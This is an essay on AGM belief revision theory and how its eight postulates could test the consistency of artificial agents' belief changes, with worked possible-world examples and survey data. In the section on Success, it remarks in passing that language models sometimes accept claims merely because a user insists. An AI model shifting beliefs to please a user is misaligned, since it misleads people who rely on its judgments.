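# Belief revision postulates as tests of consistency in artificial agents' beliefs

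## What belief revision theory describes, and what a test of it needs

Belief revision theory is a branch of logic that studies how a rational agent changes its beliefs when it learns something. Its best-known version is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. AGM consists of a short list of rules, called postulates, and proofs about which agents obey them. Researchers have mostly used the postulates to judge proposed methods of revising stored information. They might also serve as a test of an artificial agent. A tester would record what the agent believes, tell it something new, record what it believes afterwards, and check whether its changes in belief are consistent with each other.

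When an agent learns that one of its beliefs is false, logic does not always settle which of its other beliefs it should keep. Suppose that a software agent looking after a computer believes p, "the server is running", and q, "the backup succeeded", and then learns that q is false. It has to give up q, but it could consistently keep p or give it up, because a failed backup is compatible with a running server and with a stopped one. The choice depends on what else the agent knows about backups. They may fail for many ordinary reasons, in which case the server is probably fine, or they may hardly ever fail on this machine unless the server has crashed, in which case p is probably false too.

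Logicians lay out such a case in possible worlds. A possible world is one complete way of settling every sentence of the language as true or false, and two sentences give four of them:

| World | p: the server is running | q: the backup succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | true | true |
| w2 | true | false |
| w3 | false | true |
| w4 | false | false |

At first the agent believes w1 is the actual world. The news rules out w1 and w3. The agent now has three consistent options: accept w2 and keep p, accept w4 and conclude that the server is down, or leave both open and suspend judgement about the server.

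### Belief sets and the three kinds of change

The notation here follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*. For any set X of sentences, Cn(X) is the set of all sentences that follow from X. A belief set K is a set of sentences that contains all its own consequences, so K = Cn(K). The agent above starts with K = Cn({p, q}), which contains every sentence true in w1. If equivalent sentences count as one, the language has sixteen sentences and K contains eight of them, including "p or q", "p if and only if q", and "if p then q".

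These extra sentences explain why removing q may also mean removing p. K contains "If the server is running, the backup succeeded" merely because it contains q, since in classical logic an "if" sentence is true whenever its second half is. Together with p, however, this conditional implies q. An agent that removed q but kept both p and the conditional would still be committed to q, so it must also remove one of them.

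No real agent believes all the consequences of its beliefs, and the theory does not depend on anyone doing so. The philosopher Isaac Levi read a belief set as a list of commitments, the sentences an agent ought to accept given what it already accepts, and he expected agents to fall short of them. Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, similarly says that a belief set captures the import of an agent's beliefs, which may differ from what the agent would assent to or has stored.

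AGM has three operations on belief sets. Expansion, K+A, adds the sentence A and everything that follows from K and A together, giving Cn(K ∪ {A}), and removes nothing. Contraction, K÷A, gives up A and adds nothing. Revision, K\*A, accepts A and removes whatever would make the result inconsistent. Expansion alone would fail in the server case because the expanded set would contain both q and ¬q, and in classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction.

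Revision avoids this by way of the Levi identity:

K\*A = (K ÷ ¬A) + A

To revise its beliefs by A, an agent first gives up ¬A and then adds A. In the example, A is ¬q, so the agent gives up q and then adds ¬q. It can give up q in three ways, and each leads to one of the three positions described above.

| What remains after giving up q | Worlds left open | Belief set after adding ¬q | View of the server |
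|---|---|---|---|
| Cn({p}) | w1, w2 | Cn({p, ¬q}) | running |
| Cn({p if and only if q}) | w1, w4 | Cn({¬p, ¬q}) | stopped |
| Cn({if q then p}) | w1, w2, w4 | Cn({¬q}) | none |

The agent's only choice is in the contraction, because the addition afterwards is mechanical. Requiring the agent to give up as little as possible does not settle that choice. Cn({p}) and Cn({p if and only if q}) are both as large as they can be, since restoring any lost belief to either one brings q back, and neither contains the other. Doyle gives a simpler example, in which an agent stores two independent sentences and has to stop believing their conjunction. Dropping either sentence is enough, and neither loss is smaller than the other.

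The same problem arises without "if" sentences. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) adapts a textbook example in which someone believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that the two are compatriots, and then learns that Massaguassú is in Brazil. Giving up any one of the three original beliefs restores consistency, and which one to give up depends on how much the person trusts each.

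Contraction can also be recovered from revision. By the Harper identity, K÷A consists of the members of K that would survive if the agent came to accept ¬A. A test can therefore work with revisions alone. This helps the tester, because it is easy to tell an agent that the backup failed but much harder to make it stop believing that the backup succeeded without telling it anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who gives up a belief has also usually learned something against it.

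### Where the theory came from

One source of the theory was practical programming. In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle published a "truth maintenance system", a type of program that he later called a reason maintenance system. It kept a network of nodes, each standing for a piece of information, and a record of reasons. A reason listed some nodes that had to be "in" (currently believed), some that had to be "out", and the node that followed if they were. In the server case, the reason for q might be that "the log reports success" is in and "the log is corrupt" is out. When "the log is corrupt" comes in, q goes out. p stays in if the server has answered a signal, but goes out if its only ground was the successful backup. The program determines whether to keep p by looking up the recorded reasons for it, which a belief set does not contain.

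Many later descriptions say these programs keep beliefs logically consistent, which Doyle rejects as a misrepresentation. The program had no access to what its nodes meant, so the larger system had to mark certain nodes as contradictions. When one of those nodes became a belief, a backtracking routine looked for an assumption underneath it to defeat. If the routine found none, the contradiction remained a belief.

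The philosophical work dates from the 1970s, when Levi posed many of the problems the field still studies and supplied much of its formal framework. Gärdenfors came to the subject through conditional sentences, which are closely tied to belief change because one way to decide whether to accept "if A, then B" is to suppose A and see whether you would then accept B. Alchourrón, in Buenos Aires, and Makinson, then in Beirut, had been working on legal codes. When a legislature wants to repeal a rule that also follows from several others taken together, it faces a form of the server problem, since it must decide which of those others to repeal.

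*On the logic of theory change* (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1985) combined two lines of earlier work: Gärdenfors's general postulates for giving up and revising beliefs, and Alchourrón and Makinson's study of contractions that keep as much as possible. The three turned to a broader class of contractions, which they named partial meet contraction. In this kind of contraction, the agent considers all the largest subsets of K that do not imply the unwanted sentence, selects the best of them, and keeps only the sentences that the selected subsets share. The server case has two such subsets, shown in the first two rows of the second table. Selecting both yields the third row.

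The broader class was needed because both extremes give bad results. Suppose that the language also contains r, "the disk is encrypted", and that the agent has no opinion about r. If the agent always selects exactly one largest subset, then when it learns that the backup failed, it also forms an opinion about r and every other question the language can express. If it always selects all the largest subsets, it is left with only the news and its consequences. Partial meet contraction allows any selection in between.

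### Postulates and representation theorems

No single operation is the uniquely correct way to revise beliefs, so AGM uses postulates that constrain the result of a revision but not the steps an agent takes to reach it. For instance, one of the eight postulates for revision requires that the new information be among the agent's beliefs afterwards. A program that searches through recorded reasons could satisfy it, and so could a person working with pencil and paper or a system whose workings nobody understands. This makes the postulates attractive as a test for artificial agents, which may differ in design.

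It also limits what a single observation can reveal. All three responses to the failed backup are acceptable under AGM, so an agent passes by settling on any one of them, which shows little. The test becomes demanding when it compares the agent's responses to several related inputs, because some combinations of individually acceptable responses are not acceptable together. Almeida and Casals point out that exact AGM revision is computationally intractable in the worst case, and that the theory offers little guidance on where an agent's preferences among beliefs should come from. The intractability alone would make some failures in a large system unsurprising.

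We need a representation theorem to know what a pass would mean. Such a theorem proves that everything obeying certain abstract rules can be described by a more concrete kind of structure. Makinson (2007), in *Completeness Theorems, Representation Theorems*, gives the basic example that every Boolean algebra (a structure defined by a handful of equations) has the same form as a collection of sets. The theorems for belief change are similar. An operation obeys the six basic postulates for revision exactly when some partial meet contraction, followed by expansion, produces it. With all eight postulates, the structure is more constrained and amounts to a single ranking of possible worlds by plausibility.

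Makinson contrasts such representation theorems with completeness theorems, which are more familiar in logic. A representation theorem applies to each revision operation individually, so that a given operation obeys the rules if and only if that operation has the structure. The matching completeness theorem would concern only what holds for all rule-obeying operations. For belief revision that is almost nothing, since the only beliefs that every such agent must hold after learning A, whatever it believed before, are the logical consequences of A. A tester needs the representation theorem because the test concerns one particular agent.

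### What a test has to record

In AGM, revision is a function that takes a belief set and an input and returns a new belief set, with no explicit mention of time. A test has to establish from observation the agent's beliefs before the change, the input, and the agent's beliefs afterwards. It also needs some reason to think that the same agent in the same state gave all the answers.

A tester can list an agent's beliefs in full only in toy cases. With two basic sentences, there are sixteen sentences that differ in meaning, but with five there are 32 possible worlds and more than four billion such sentences. It is therefore reasonable for the tester to ask about a few and infer the rest. But if the tester credits the agent with every consequence of its answers, the agent can no longer fail the requirement to believe those consequences, because the tester has already assumed that it does.

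A tester can easily misidentify the input. A tester who sends the message "the backup failed" may assume that the agent has learned ¬q, when it has learned only that somebody sent the message. If the agent distrusts the sender and still believes q, it has revised by a different sentence, so the result doesn't show that it mishandled ¬q. The old beliefs and the new information must also concern the same situation, because AGM's rules for revision are meant for correcting beliefs about a situation that has not changed. An agent that hears at noon that the server has just stopped need not conclude that it was wrong at eleven to believe the server was running.

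The easiest requirement to overlook is probably that the agent must start each revision from the same state. An agent that has just accepted ¬q no longer has the belief set K, so to compare K\*¬q with K\*¬p, the tester must return it to its earlier state between the two revisions. People cannot do this on request. Software often can if the tester saves a copy beforehand, although a program that chooses its answers partly at random may still respond differently on each run.

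A test has to hold fixed the agent's whole epistemic state, meaning its belief set together with whatever determines how the agent would revise it. Holding only the belief set fixed is not sufficient either. Suppose two agents both believe p and q, and on learning that the backup failed, one keeps p and the other gives it up. Each may be coherent, but a tester who mistook them for one agent would record two different results for the same revision and conclude that the agent was incoherent.

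Most of this was straightforward for the early AI programs. Doyle's system kept an explicit record of which nodes were in and which were out, so anyone who knew what the nodes stood for could read off its beliefs before and after a change. A neural network has no such record, so a tester has to infer its beliefs from its outputs or internal activity. An apparent violation of a postulate may then result from an error in that inference.

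## The eight postulates and the fault each one detects

In the table of postulates below, K\*A is revision and K+A is expansion, as before, and "∧" means "and".

| | Name | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| K\*1 | Closure | K\*A = Cn(K\*A) | The agent believes everything that follows from its new beliefs. |
| K\*2 | Success | A ∈ K\*A | It believes the new information. |
| K\*3 | Inclusion | K\*A ⊆ K+A | It adds nothing that does not follow from its old beliefs and the new information together. |
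| K\*4 | Vacuity | If ¬A ∉ K, then K+A ⊆ K\*A | If the new information does not contradict its old beliefs, it keeps them all and draws the consequences. |
| K\*5 | Consistency | If A is consistent, so is K\*A | It does not end up contradicting itself unless the new information is itself a contradiction. |
| K\*6 | Extensionality | If A and B are logically equivalent, K\*A = K\*B | The wording of the new information makes no difference. |
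| K\*7 | Superexpansion | K\*(A ∧ B) ⊆ (K\*A)+B | Whatever it believes on learning A and B together, it could also reach by learning A and simply adding B. |
| K\*8 | Subexpansion | If ¬B ∉ K\*A, then (K\*A)+B ⊆ K\*(A ∧ B) | If B is compatible with its beliefs after learning A, then whatever it could reach by adding B, it also believes on learning both together. |

Only Extensionality, Superexpansion and Subexpansion involve more than one revision, and K is the same throughout each of them, as Freund and Lehmann (1994) point out in *Belief revision and rational inference*. A tester can therefore look for violations of the other five postulates after a single revision, but has to compare revisions that start from the same state to find violations of these three.

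### Faults that show in a single revision

Suppose again that the agent believes p, "the server is running", and q, "the backup succeeded", and then learns ¬q, "the backup failed". It breaks Success if it still believes q or ends up with no view on whether the backup succeeded. The tester finds this out by asking about the backup afterwards. The agent breaks Consistency if it accepts ¬q but keeps both p and "if the server is running, the backup succeeded", because the three can't all be true. Each of these answers may look reasonable alone, so the tester has to collect all three and check them together.

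The usual version of Consistency applies even when K is inconsistent, so an agent with contradictory beliefs about the backup would have to resolve them on learning that the disk is encrypted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *AGM Postulates* gives a shorter list of the postulates, in which Consistency does not apply to an agent whose beliefs were already inconsistent. That version is probably fairer when the tester knows only some of the agent's starting beliefs.

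Inclusion and Vacuity do not constrain the result in this case. Since ¬q contradicts K, the expansion K+¬q contains every sentence, so any result satisfies Inclusion. Vacuity applies only to new information that is compatible with K. Testing these two postulates requires an agent that believes neither some sentence nor its negation.

Suppose an agent believes only p and has no opinion about the backup, so w1 and w2 are both open. It then learns that the backup failed. Vacuity requires it to keep p, even if it takes the failed backup as a bad sign for the server. An agent that had believed both p and q could have given up p on the same news without breaking any postulate. But the agent that believes only p had already allowed for a failed backup and still believed that the server was running. Under AGM, believing p while leaving q open means believing p whether or not q is true. This is a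 strong reading of belief, and some accounts that tie belief to probability conflict with it. The fault is also hard to observe, because the tester must first establish that the agent does not believe q, and an agent that believes q may still not assert it.

An agent breaks Inclusion by concluding more than its old beliefs and the new information imply. Suppose it has no opinion about either sentence, learns that the backup succeeded, and comes to believe that the server is running. If it already believed "if the backup succeeded, the server is running", this is a simple deduction and p belongs to K+q. If it did not, it has broken Inclusion. The tester therefore has to ask about the conditional before the revision and about the server after it. People often make such inferences, and many are sensible. A defender of Inclusion would say that anyone prepared to infer p from q should count as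 already believing the conditional.

Together, Inclusion and Vacuity leave the agent no choice when the news is compatible with its beliefs, since K\*A must then equal K+A.

### Faults that show only when revisions are compared

For the other three postulates, the agent believes both p and q and then learns that they are not both true. This rules out w1 and leaves w2, w3 and w4.

This news can be worded as "if the server is running, the backup failed" or as "if the backup succeeded, the server is not running". The two are logically equivalent, since each is false only in w1. An agent might treat the "if" part as settled. It would then keep p and give up q after the first wording, but keep q and give up p after the second. Either result is acceptable alone, but together they violate Extensionality. A tester can detect this by giving each wording to a separate copy of the agent and comparing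 the answers.

Superexpansion and Subexpansion concern what happens when the agent learns something more specific. In the next table, one copy of the agent learns "not both", and another learns "not both, and the backup failed".

| Worlds left open after "not both" | Worlds left open after "not both, and the backup failed" | Postulate broken |
|---|---|---|
| w2, w3, w4 | w2 | Superexpansion |
| w2 | w2, w4 | Subexpansion |
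| w2 | w2 | none |

The agent that breaks Superexpansion responds to "not both" by suspending judgement about everything else. Adding the failed backup to those beliefs would leave w2 and w4 open, so the agent would have no view on whether the server is running. Yet when it learns the two facts together, it concludes that the server is running. The agent that breaks Subexpansion responds to "not both" by concluding that the server is running and the backup failed. Learning that the backup failed should then change nothing, because the agent already believes it. But when it learns the two facts together, it loses its belief that the server is running.

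Some authors replace Superexpansion with a condition that is equivalent to it given the six basic postulates. *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* (2023) lists it in this form:

K\*A ∩ K\*B ⊆ K\*(A ∨ B)

If the agent would believe something on learning A, and would also believe it on learning B, it must believe it on learning only that A or B is true. Suppose the agent would believe the server was running if it learned that the backup had failed, and would believe the backup had succeeded if it learned that the server was down. In both cases, it would believe that the server is running, the backup succeeded, or both. It must therefore believe this too when it learns only that the backup failed, the server is down, or both. This form takes three revisions to test instead of two, but the inputs are short and natural, which helps with an agent that works in English.

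Two of the basic postulates are also special cases of the supplementary ones, as *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (2026) notes. Let A be a tautology, such as "the server is running or it is not". An agent with consistent beliefs learns nothing from A, so K\*A is just K. Superexpansion then reduces to K\*B ⊆ K+B, which is Inclusion, and Subexpansion likewise reduces to Vacuity. A single revision is enough to test Inclusion and Vacuity because K+B is built from the agent's original beliefs.

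The eight postulates fail to detect one fairly obvious fault. Suppose an agent adds compatible news to its beliefs in the normal way, but on learning anything that contradicts them forgets everything except the news and its consequences. When told that the backup failed, it no longer has any opinion about the server or the disk's encryption. An agent that always does this satisfies every postulate. Freund and Lehmann list among the main complaints against AGM that the postulates do not seem to make the agent keep as much as possible when the input contradicts K. The philosopher Hans Rott goes further in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, attacking the common view that theories of this kind rest on a principle of minimal change. A tester who wants to penalise needless forgetting has to add their own criterion.

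### Closure and the size of the vocabulary

Closure seems easy to check after one revision. If the agent believes that the server is running and that the backup failed, it should also accept "the server is running and the backup failed", and the tester only has to ask whether it does.

But no finite reasoner can satisfy Closure in full. Every belief has infinitely many consequences, since p alone implies "p or q", "p or r", and so on. Many other consequences are out of reach because their proofs are too long or too hard to find. For example, an agent that believed the axioms of arithmetic would have to believe every theorem as well. Philosophers use the term logical omniscience for believing every consequence of one's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a clearly unrealistic idealisation, but adds that an interesting formal theory seems difficult to obtain without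 it. So every actual agent would fail a test that applied Closure without limits.

A practical test therefore has to fix a small vocabulary and one standard wording for each sentence. In the server example, the tester can ask about all sixteen sentences. A third basic sentence raises the number to 256, which software can still handle, and a fourth raises it to 65,536. Within such a vocabulary, Closure becomes a requirement that an agent can meet or fail, and the tester can count the failures. It is best to count them before filling in the consequences of the agent's answers in order to check the other postulates. The main drawback of a small vocabulary is that the tester will not notice if the agent changes its mind about something outside it.

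### Success and unreliable sources

Success requires the agent to accept any input, however unreliable its source. Bonanno (2019), in *Credible Information, Allowable Information and Belief Revision*, gives the example of a headline from the 2016 US presidential campaign that said Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump. Many readers dismissed it as fake news. If the input was the headline's claim, those readers violated Success.

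According to Freund and Lehmann, AGM assumes that the agent has some good reason to prefer the new information to its old beliefs, so it does not really recommend believing such headlines. They say that preferring new information is not the right policy in every situation. On this reading, the agent decides whether to trust the source before the revision begins, and AGM does not cover that decision.

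Credibility-limited revision brings this decision into the theory. Hansson, Fermé and colleagues (2001), in *Credibility limited revision*, studied five types of construction in which the agent does not always accept the input. The basic idea needs only a set C of credible sentences. Writing K?A for the result:

K?A = K\*A if A is in C, and K?A = K if it is not

There are various ways to specify C. In Makinson's screened revision, the agent has core beliefs that it will not give up, and it accepts an input only if the input is consistent with them.

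Closure still holds after this change because K and K\*A are both belief sets, and Inclusion still holds because K is part of K+A. Extensionality holds if the agent never finds one sentence credible and an equivalent one not. Consistency holds if the agent's beliefs were consistent to begin with. Success weakens to the condition that the agent either believes A afterwards or has not changed its beliefs at all. Vacuity also weakens, because an agent with no opinion about whether the backup failed may reject a report that it did, and then it keeps its old beliefs without adding the report to them.

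Superexpansion and Subexpansion hold as long as the agent finds both A and A ∧ B credible, but they can fail when it accepts one and refuses the other. Suppose the agent believes that the backup succeeded (p) and that the server is up (q). It would accept the report "the backup failed", and would then have no view of the server, but it would refuse "the backup failed and the server is down" as too far-fetched. Adding "the server is down" to its beliefs after the first report gives ¬p and ¬q, but after the second report it still believes p and q, so both postulates fail.

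An agent can refuse to accept an input and still change its beliefs in response. Bonanno describes a detective who believes that Ann is innocent because of her impeccable past, and then finds evidence that points to her. The detective might stop believing that Ann is innocent without concluding that she is guilty. Bonanno calls such information "allowable", and defines the result as K ∩ (K\*A), the old beliefs that would also have survived full acceptance. By the Harper identity, this is the same as giving up ¬A. In the server case, if the agent would keep p after fully accepting that the backup failed, it ends up believing p and having no view about q. Garapa independently developed a similar scheme in *Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions*.

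An agent that rightly rejects a false claim fails Success as literally stated, while an agent that believes whatever it is told always passes. A high score may therefore be a bad sign, particularly in language models, which sometimes accept a claim merely because the user insists on it. One remedy is to use only inputs that the agent has every reason to accept, such as an entry in a log it already trusts. Another is to test the weaker condition, that the agent either accepts the input or leaves its beliefs unchanged. An agent fails this condition if it refuses to believe that the backup failed but stops believing that the server is running. However, an agent that refuses every input satisfies all the remaining conditions without revising anything, so the tester also has to report how many inputs the agent refused, and which ones.

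### A counterexample, and the reply that the agent learned more

According to Freund and Lehmann, some authors reject Subexpansion, mostly because they want to add other postulates that are inconsistent with it. Rott (2004), in *A counterexample to six fundamental principles of belief formation*, criticizes it more directly. In the paper's example, a philosophy department is hiring a metaphysician, and an onlooker knows three of the applicants. Andrews is the best metaphysician but weak in logic. Becker is good at metaphysics and competent in logic. Cortez is a superb logician who has done little metaphysics. If the onlooker learns from the dean that the job will go to Andrews or Becker, they conclude that Andrews will get it. If they learn instead that it will go to Andrews, Becker or Cortez, they reason that the committee must care about logic, since otherwise Cortez would not be in the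 running, and conclude that Becker will get it.

Both conclusions seem sensible, but together they break the supplementary postulates. Let A be "Andrews, Becker or Cortez will get the job" and let B be "Andrews or Becker will get it". After learning A, the onlooker believes that Becker will get the job. B follows from this, so adding B to the onlooker's beliefs changes nothing. Since A ∧ B is equivalent to B, Superexpansion and Subexpansion together require the onlooker to favour Becker after learning only B. But in that case the onlooker favours Andrews.

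Rott traces the trouble to a problem in the theory of rational choice. A diner may prefer fish to steak, then switch to steak on learning that the restaurant also serves snails, because snails suggest a chef skilled enough to cook steak well. The additional option is informative even though the diner does not choose it. Bonanno explains that belief revision has the same formal structure as choice. The input determines a set of possible worlds, and the agent selects the most plausible ones.

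Defenders of the postulates usually argue that the onlooker learned both the stated sentence and the fact that the dean chose to mention Cortez. AGM leaves such facts out. *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* explains that after an agent revises by a sentence, its belief set contains that sentence and its consequences, but nothing corresponding to "it was informed that" the sentence is true. In a richer language that included such facts, the dean's two announcements would be different inputs, neither of which followed from the other, and the supplementary postulates would not require the onlooker to draw the same conclusion from them.

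I find this convincing for Rott's case, but a tester cannot accept it without limits.

Almost any inconsistent pair of responses could be explained as a reaction to some difference between the two messages. The tester should therefore decide in advance what counts as the input, and make the choice of message as uninformative as possible. One way is to roll a die to choose which question the dean answers, and to tell the agent so. If the die roll is the only reason the dean says that the job will go to one of the three, the mention of Cortez reveals nothing about what the committee wants, and so can't justify a switch from Andrews to Becker.

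### What people accept

Two surveys at the University of Cape Town tested people on translated versions of the postulates. *Cognitive Defeasible Reasoning* (Baker, Denny and colleagues, 2020) reports the earlier one, which recruited 40 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and used 30 of the responses. Some questions were about everyday things, such as smoking or a bag of stationery, and others used letters in place of sentences. An answer counted as a hit if it matched the answer implied by the postulates.

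Baker (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation for Patterns of Belief Change in Human Reasoning*, split each postulate into a premise and a conclusion and asked participants to rate the plausibility of each from 1 to 10. Fifty people in the United States took the first half of the survey, and 35 completed both halves. Baker recorded a violation when a participant rated the premise above 5 and the conclusion 5 or below.

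| Postulate | Baker and colleagues: hits in everyday scenarios | Baker and colleagues: hits with letters | Baker: violations among 35 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | 100% | 53% | 4 and 1 (two parts) |
| Success | 90% | 77% | 5 |
| Inclusion | 23% | 60% | 1 |
| Vacuity | 50% | 57% | 2 |
| Consistency | 50% | 37% | 1 |
| Extensionality | 27% | 40% | 9 |
| Superexpansion | 38% | 37% | 4 |
| Subexpansion | 77% | 40% | 1 |

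Baker and colleagues counted a postulate as matching human reasoning if it reached 50% in both forms, a threshold they admit is arbitrary. Closure, Success and Vacuity met it. The result for Vacuity is weak, since 15 and 17 hits out of 30 are about what guessing would produce on a yes-or-no question. The later survey looks much more favourable to AGM, with 29 of the 35 participants committing at most one violation. However, participants read definitions of terms such as "revision" and "expansion" and judged statements about an unspecified knowledge base K, without revising any beliefs themselves. Baker found a statistically significant link between accepting the premise and accepting the conclusion for three postulates. The link was significant for Consistency on all three tests applied, but for Inclusion and Subexpansion on only one, which the thesis calls unreliable for small counts. Thirty-five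 people and one example per postulate are too few to support the claim that these three results extend to English speakers in general.

Extensionality did badly in both surveys. (The thesis gives 19 violations in places, but its own totals imply nine.) Baker asked participants whether "if Noel W is a firefighter then Noel W is strong" is equivalent to "either Noel W is not a firefighter or Noel W is strong". The two are equivalent in classical logic, but 22 of the 35 participants did not accept this. They disagreed with the logician's treatment of "if", and that disagreement arose before any question about revision.

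Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, came closer to observing revision itself. They gave participants a general rule (for example, that worried people find it difficult to concentrate), a fact about a particular person, and then information that contradicted the conclusion drawn from the two. In the first experiment, with 62 people, 83% of the classifiable explanations implied changing or dropping a rule, while 17% implied changing the fact. In the third, with 60 people, participants marked each statement as one to keep, discard or alter. They made 2.14 changes on average in the simplest problems, where one was enough to restore consistency, and 3.81 in the hardest, which needed at most two.

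Vasileiou and colleagues take this as evidence that people do not revise their beliefs minimally, which seems right. But the eight postulates allow an agent to give up more than it must when new information contradicts its beliefs, so the same evidence does not show that people violate them. To find a violation, the researchers would have had to compare how the same people responded to several related inputs.

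Even clear violations would not refute the postulates as norms. AGM describes how a rational agent revises its beliefs, so people's mistakes don't count against it, just as their mistakes in addition don't count against arithmetic. It would be more troubling if people still rejected a postulate after understanding the argument for it and having a chance to reconsider, but neither Cape Town survey gave them that chance. Testers can make more immediate use of such data to check their questions. When most people fail an item, its wording is an obvious possible cause, and an artificial agent that fails the firefighter item may just be using "if" the way English speakers do.

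## Plausibility orderings and the theorem that links them to the postulates

An agent that obeys all eight postulates behaves as if it had ranked the possible worlds by plausibility before learning anything new. The worlds that fit its current beliefs come first. When it learns A, it discards the worlds where A is false, takes the most plausible of the rest, and believes whatever is true in all of those. Conversely, any agent that revises its beliefs this way obeys the postulates. So if an agent obeys the postulates in every possible revision from one starting set of beliefs, a single ranking accounts for all of those revisions.

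### Spheres, orderings and fallback theories

Grove (1988), in *Two modellings for theory change*, proved this with a picture that the philosopher David Lewis had used for conditionals such as "if A had happened, B would have happened". The worlds that fit K form the innermost of a series of nested sets, called spheres, and the outermost sphere contains every world. For any consistent sentence A, there must be a smallest sphere containing a world where A is true. To revise by A, the agent takes all the worlds in that sphere where A is true and believes whatever is true in all of them.

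In 1991 the computer scientists Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon gave a version for languages with finitely many basic sentences. They replaced the spheres with a plausibility ordering, a ranking in which any two worlds are comparable, ties are possible and comparisons are transitive. The worlds that fit K must share first place, with no others beside them. Write [A] for the set of A-worlds, [K] for the worlds that fit K, and min[A] for the most plausible worlds in [A]. The rule for revision is then:

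[K\*A] = min[A]

Spheres and orderings carry the same information, since each sphere consists of all the worlds down to some level of the ranking.

Lewis thought of his spheres as degrees of similarity to a given world. In *Fallbacks and push-ons*, Segerberg (2006) finds that reading unsuited to belief change. He prefers one from Lindström and Rabinowicz, in which the spheres stand for theories of varying strength. The strongest theory is the agent's current belief set, and the agent can fall back on the weaker ones. To revise by A, the agent falls back on the strongest theory compatible with A and then adds A.

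### Two agents that both pass

In the server example, p is "the server is running" and q is "the backup succeeded". Both are true in w1, only p in w2, only q in w3, and neither in w4. Suppose two agents both believe p and q. Agent R thinks backups often fail for routine reasons, while Agent C thinks they rarely fail unless the server has crashed.

| | Agent R | Agent C |
|---|---|---|
| First place | w1 | w1 |
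| Second place | w2 | w3 and w4 |
| Last place | w3 and w4 | w2 |
| First fallback theory | the server is running | if the server is running, the backup succeeded |
| On learning ¬q | w2: the server is running | w4: the server is stopped |
| On learning ¬p | w3 or w4: no view of the backup | w3 or w4: no view of the backup |
| On learning "not both" | w2: running, backup failed | w3 or w4: stopped, no view of the backup |

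When they learn that the backup failed, Agent R keeps p and Agent C gives it up. Both satisfy all eight postulates because each follows one ranking throughout. If backups on this machine fail only when the server crashes, Agent R will be wrong about the server whenever a backup fails, but it will still satisfy the postulates. Satisfying them therefore doesn't show that an agent gave up the right belief.

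The theorem also explains why the forgetful agent of the last section satisfies the postulates, even though it drops all its old beliefs whenever new information contradicts them. The agent's ranking has only two levels, with the worlds that fit K on the first and all the others tied on the second.

Even so, the postulates rule out most of the ways an agent could respond. An agent that believes exactly p, q and their consequences can receive seven different inputs that are consistent but contradict its beliefs, one for each non-empty selection of w2, w3 and w4. For each input, the six basic postulates let the agent leave open any non-empty selection of the worlds where the input is true. That gives one option for each of the three inputs true in a single world, three for each of the three inputs true in two worlds, and seven for the input true in all three, or 3 × 3 × 3 × 7 = 189 combinations.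 Only 13 of these also satisfy Superexpansion and Subexpansion, one for each way to rank three worlds when ties are allowed. An agent that chose among the 189 at random would satisfy all eight postulates about 7% of the time.

### From an ordering to the postulates

Peppas and Williams (1995), in *Constructive Modelings for Theory Change*, give a short proof that every ordering yields all eight postulates. They describe it as essentially a reconstruction of Grove's proof. Most of the steps are simple. Closure holds because the sentences true in every world of a set include all their own consequences. Success holds because every world in min[A] is an A-world, and Consistency holds because a finite, non-empty set of worlds always has a most plausible member. Extensionality holds because equivalent sentences are true in the same worlds, so rewording the input cannot change the selection.

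If A is compatible with K, A is true in some of the top-ranked worlds. Those worlds are the most plausible A-worlds, so K\*A is the same as K+A, and Inclusion and Vacuity both hold. If A contradicts K, neither postulate constrains the result, as the last section explained.

Superexpansion and Subexpansion depend on the ranking being transitive. Suppose that the agent has learned A, and that B is true in at least one of the worlds it still considers possible. Call that world w. (If there is no such world, adding B produces a contradiction, and the two postulates hold trivially.) The claim to prove is:

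min[A ∧ B] = min[A] ∩ [B]

Any world on the right is at least as plausible as every A-world, so it is at least as plausible as every world where both A and B are true. Any world on the left is at least as plausible as w, and w is at least as plausible as every A-world. By transitivity, the world on the left is also at least as plausible as every A-world, so it belongs on the right. The agent therefore ends up with the same beliefs whether it learns A and then simply adds B, or learns both together.

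### From the postulates to an ordering

The other direction starts with an agent that satisfies the postulates and constructs a ranking from its revisions. Katsuno and Mendelzon did this by comparing pairs of worlds. For any two worlds u and v, a finite language has a sentence that is true in both and in no others. If the agent considers u possible after revising K by that sentence, u counts as at least as plausible as v. In the server case, the sentence for w2 and w4 is "the backup failed", the sentence for w3 and w4 is "the server is stopped", and the sentence for w2 and w3 is "exactly one of p and q is true".

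Any two worlds u and v are comparable under this definition, because the agent must rule out every other world (by Success) and must keep at least one of the two (by Consistency).

Showing that the comparisons are transitive is harder. Suppose u is at least as plausible as v, and v is at least as plausible as x. Let S be the set of worlds the agent would leave open if it learned only that the actual world is u, v or x. By Success and Consistency, S contains at least one of the three and no other worlds.

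1. If x is in S, then so is v. The agent leaves v open when it revises by the pair v and x, and by Subexpansion it can then leave open only worlds in S.
2. If v is in S, then so is u, by the same argument applied to the pair u and v.
3. Since S contains at least one of the three worlds, it must contain u.
4. By Superexpansion, when the agent revises by the pair u and x, it leaves open every member of the pair that is in S. It therefore leaves u open, which makes u at least as plausible as x.

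The two postulates rule out comparisons that run in a circle. Suppose that when an agent learns that the backup failed, it concludes that the server is running (w2 over w4). When it learns that the server is stopped, it concludes that the backup failed (w4 over w3). When it learns that exactly one of p and q is true, it concludes that the backup succeeded and the server is stopped (w3 over w2). Each answer is reasonable on its own, but together they leave the agent with no acceptable response when it learns that p and q are not both true. If it settles on w2, for instance, it should have chosen w2 when it learned that exactly one was true, but it chose w3. If it leaves all three worlds open, it should have had no view on whether the server was running when it learned that the backup failed.

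Superexpansion and Subexpansion also guarantee that a ranking built from pairs reproduces every other revision, including revisions by sentences true in many worlds. The agent leaves a world open after learning A exactly when that world survives comparison with every other A-world.

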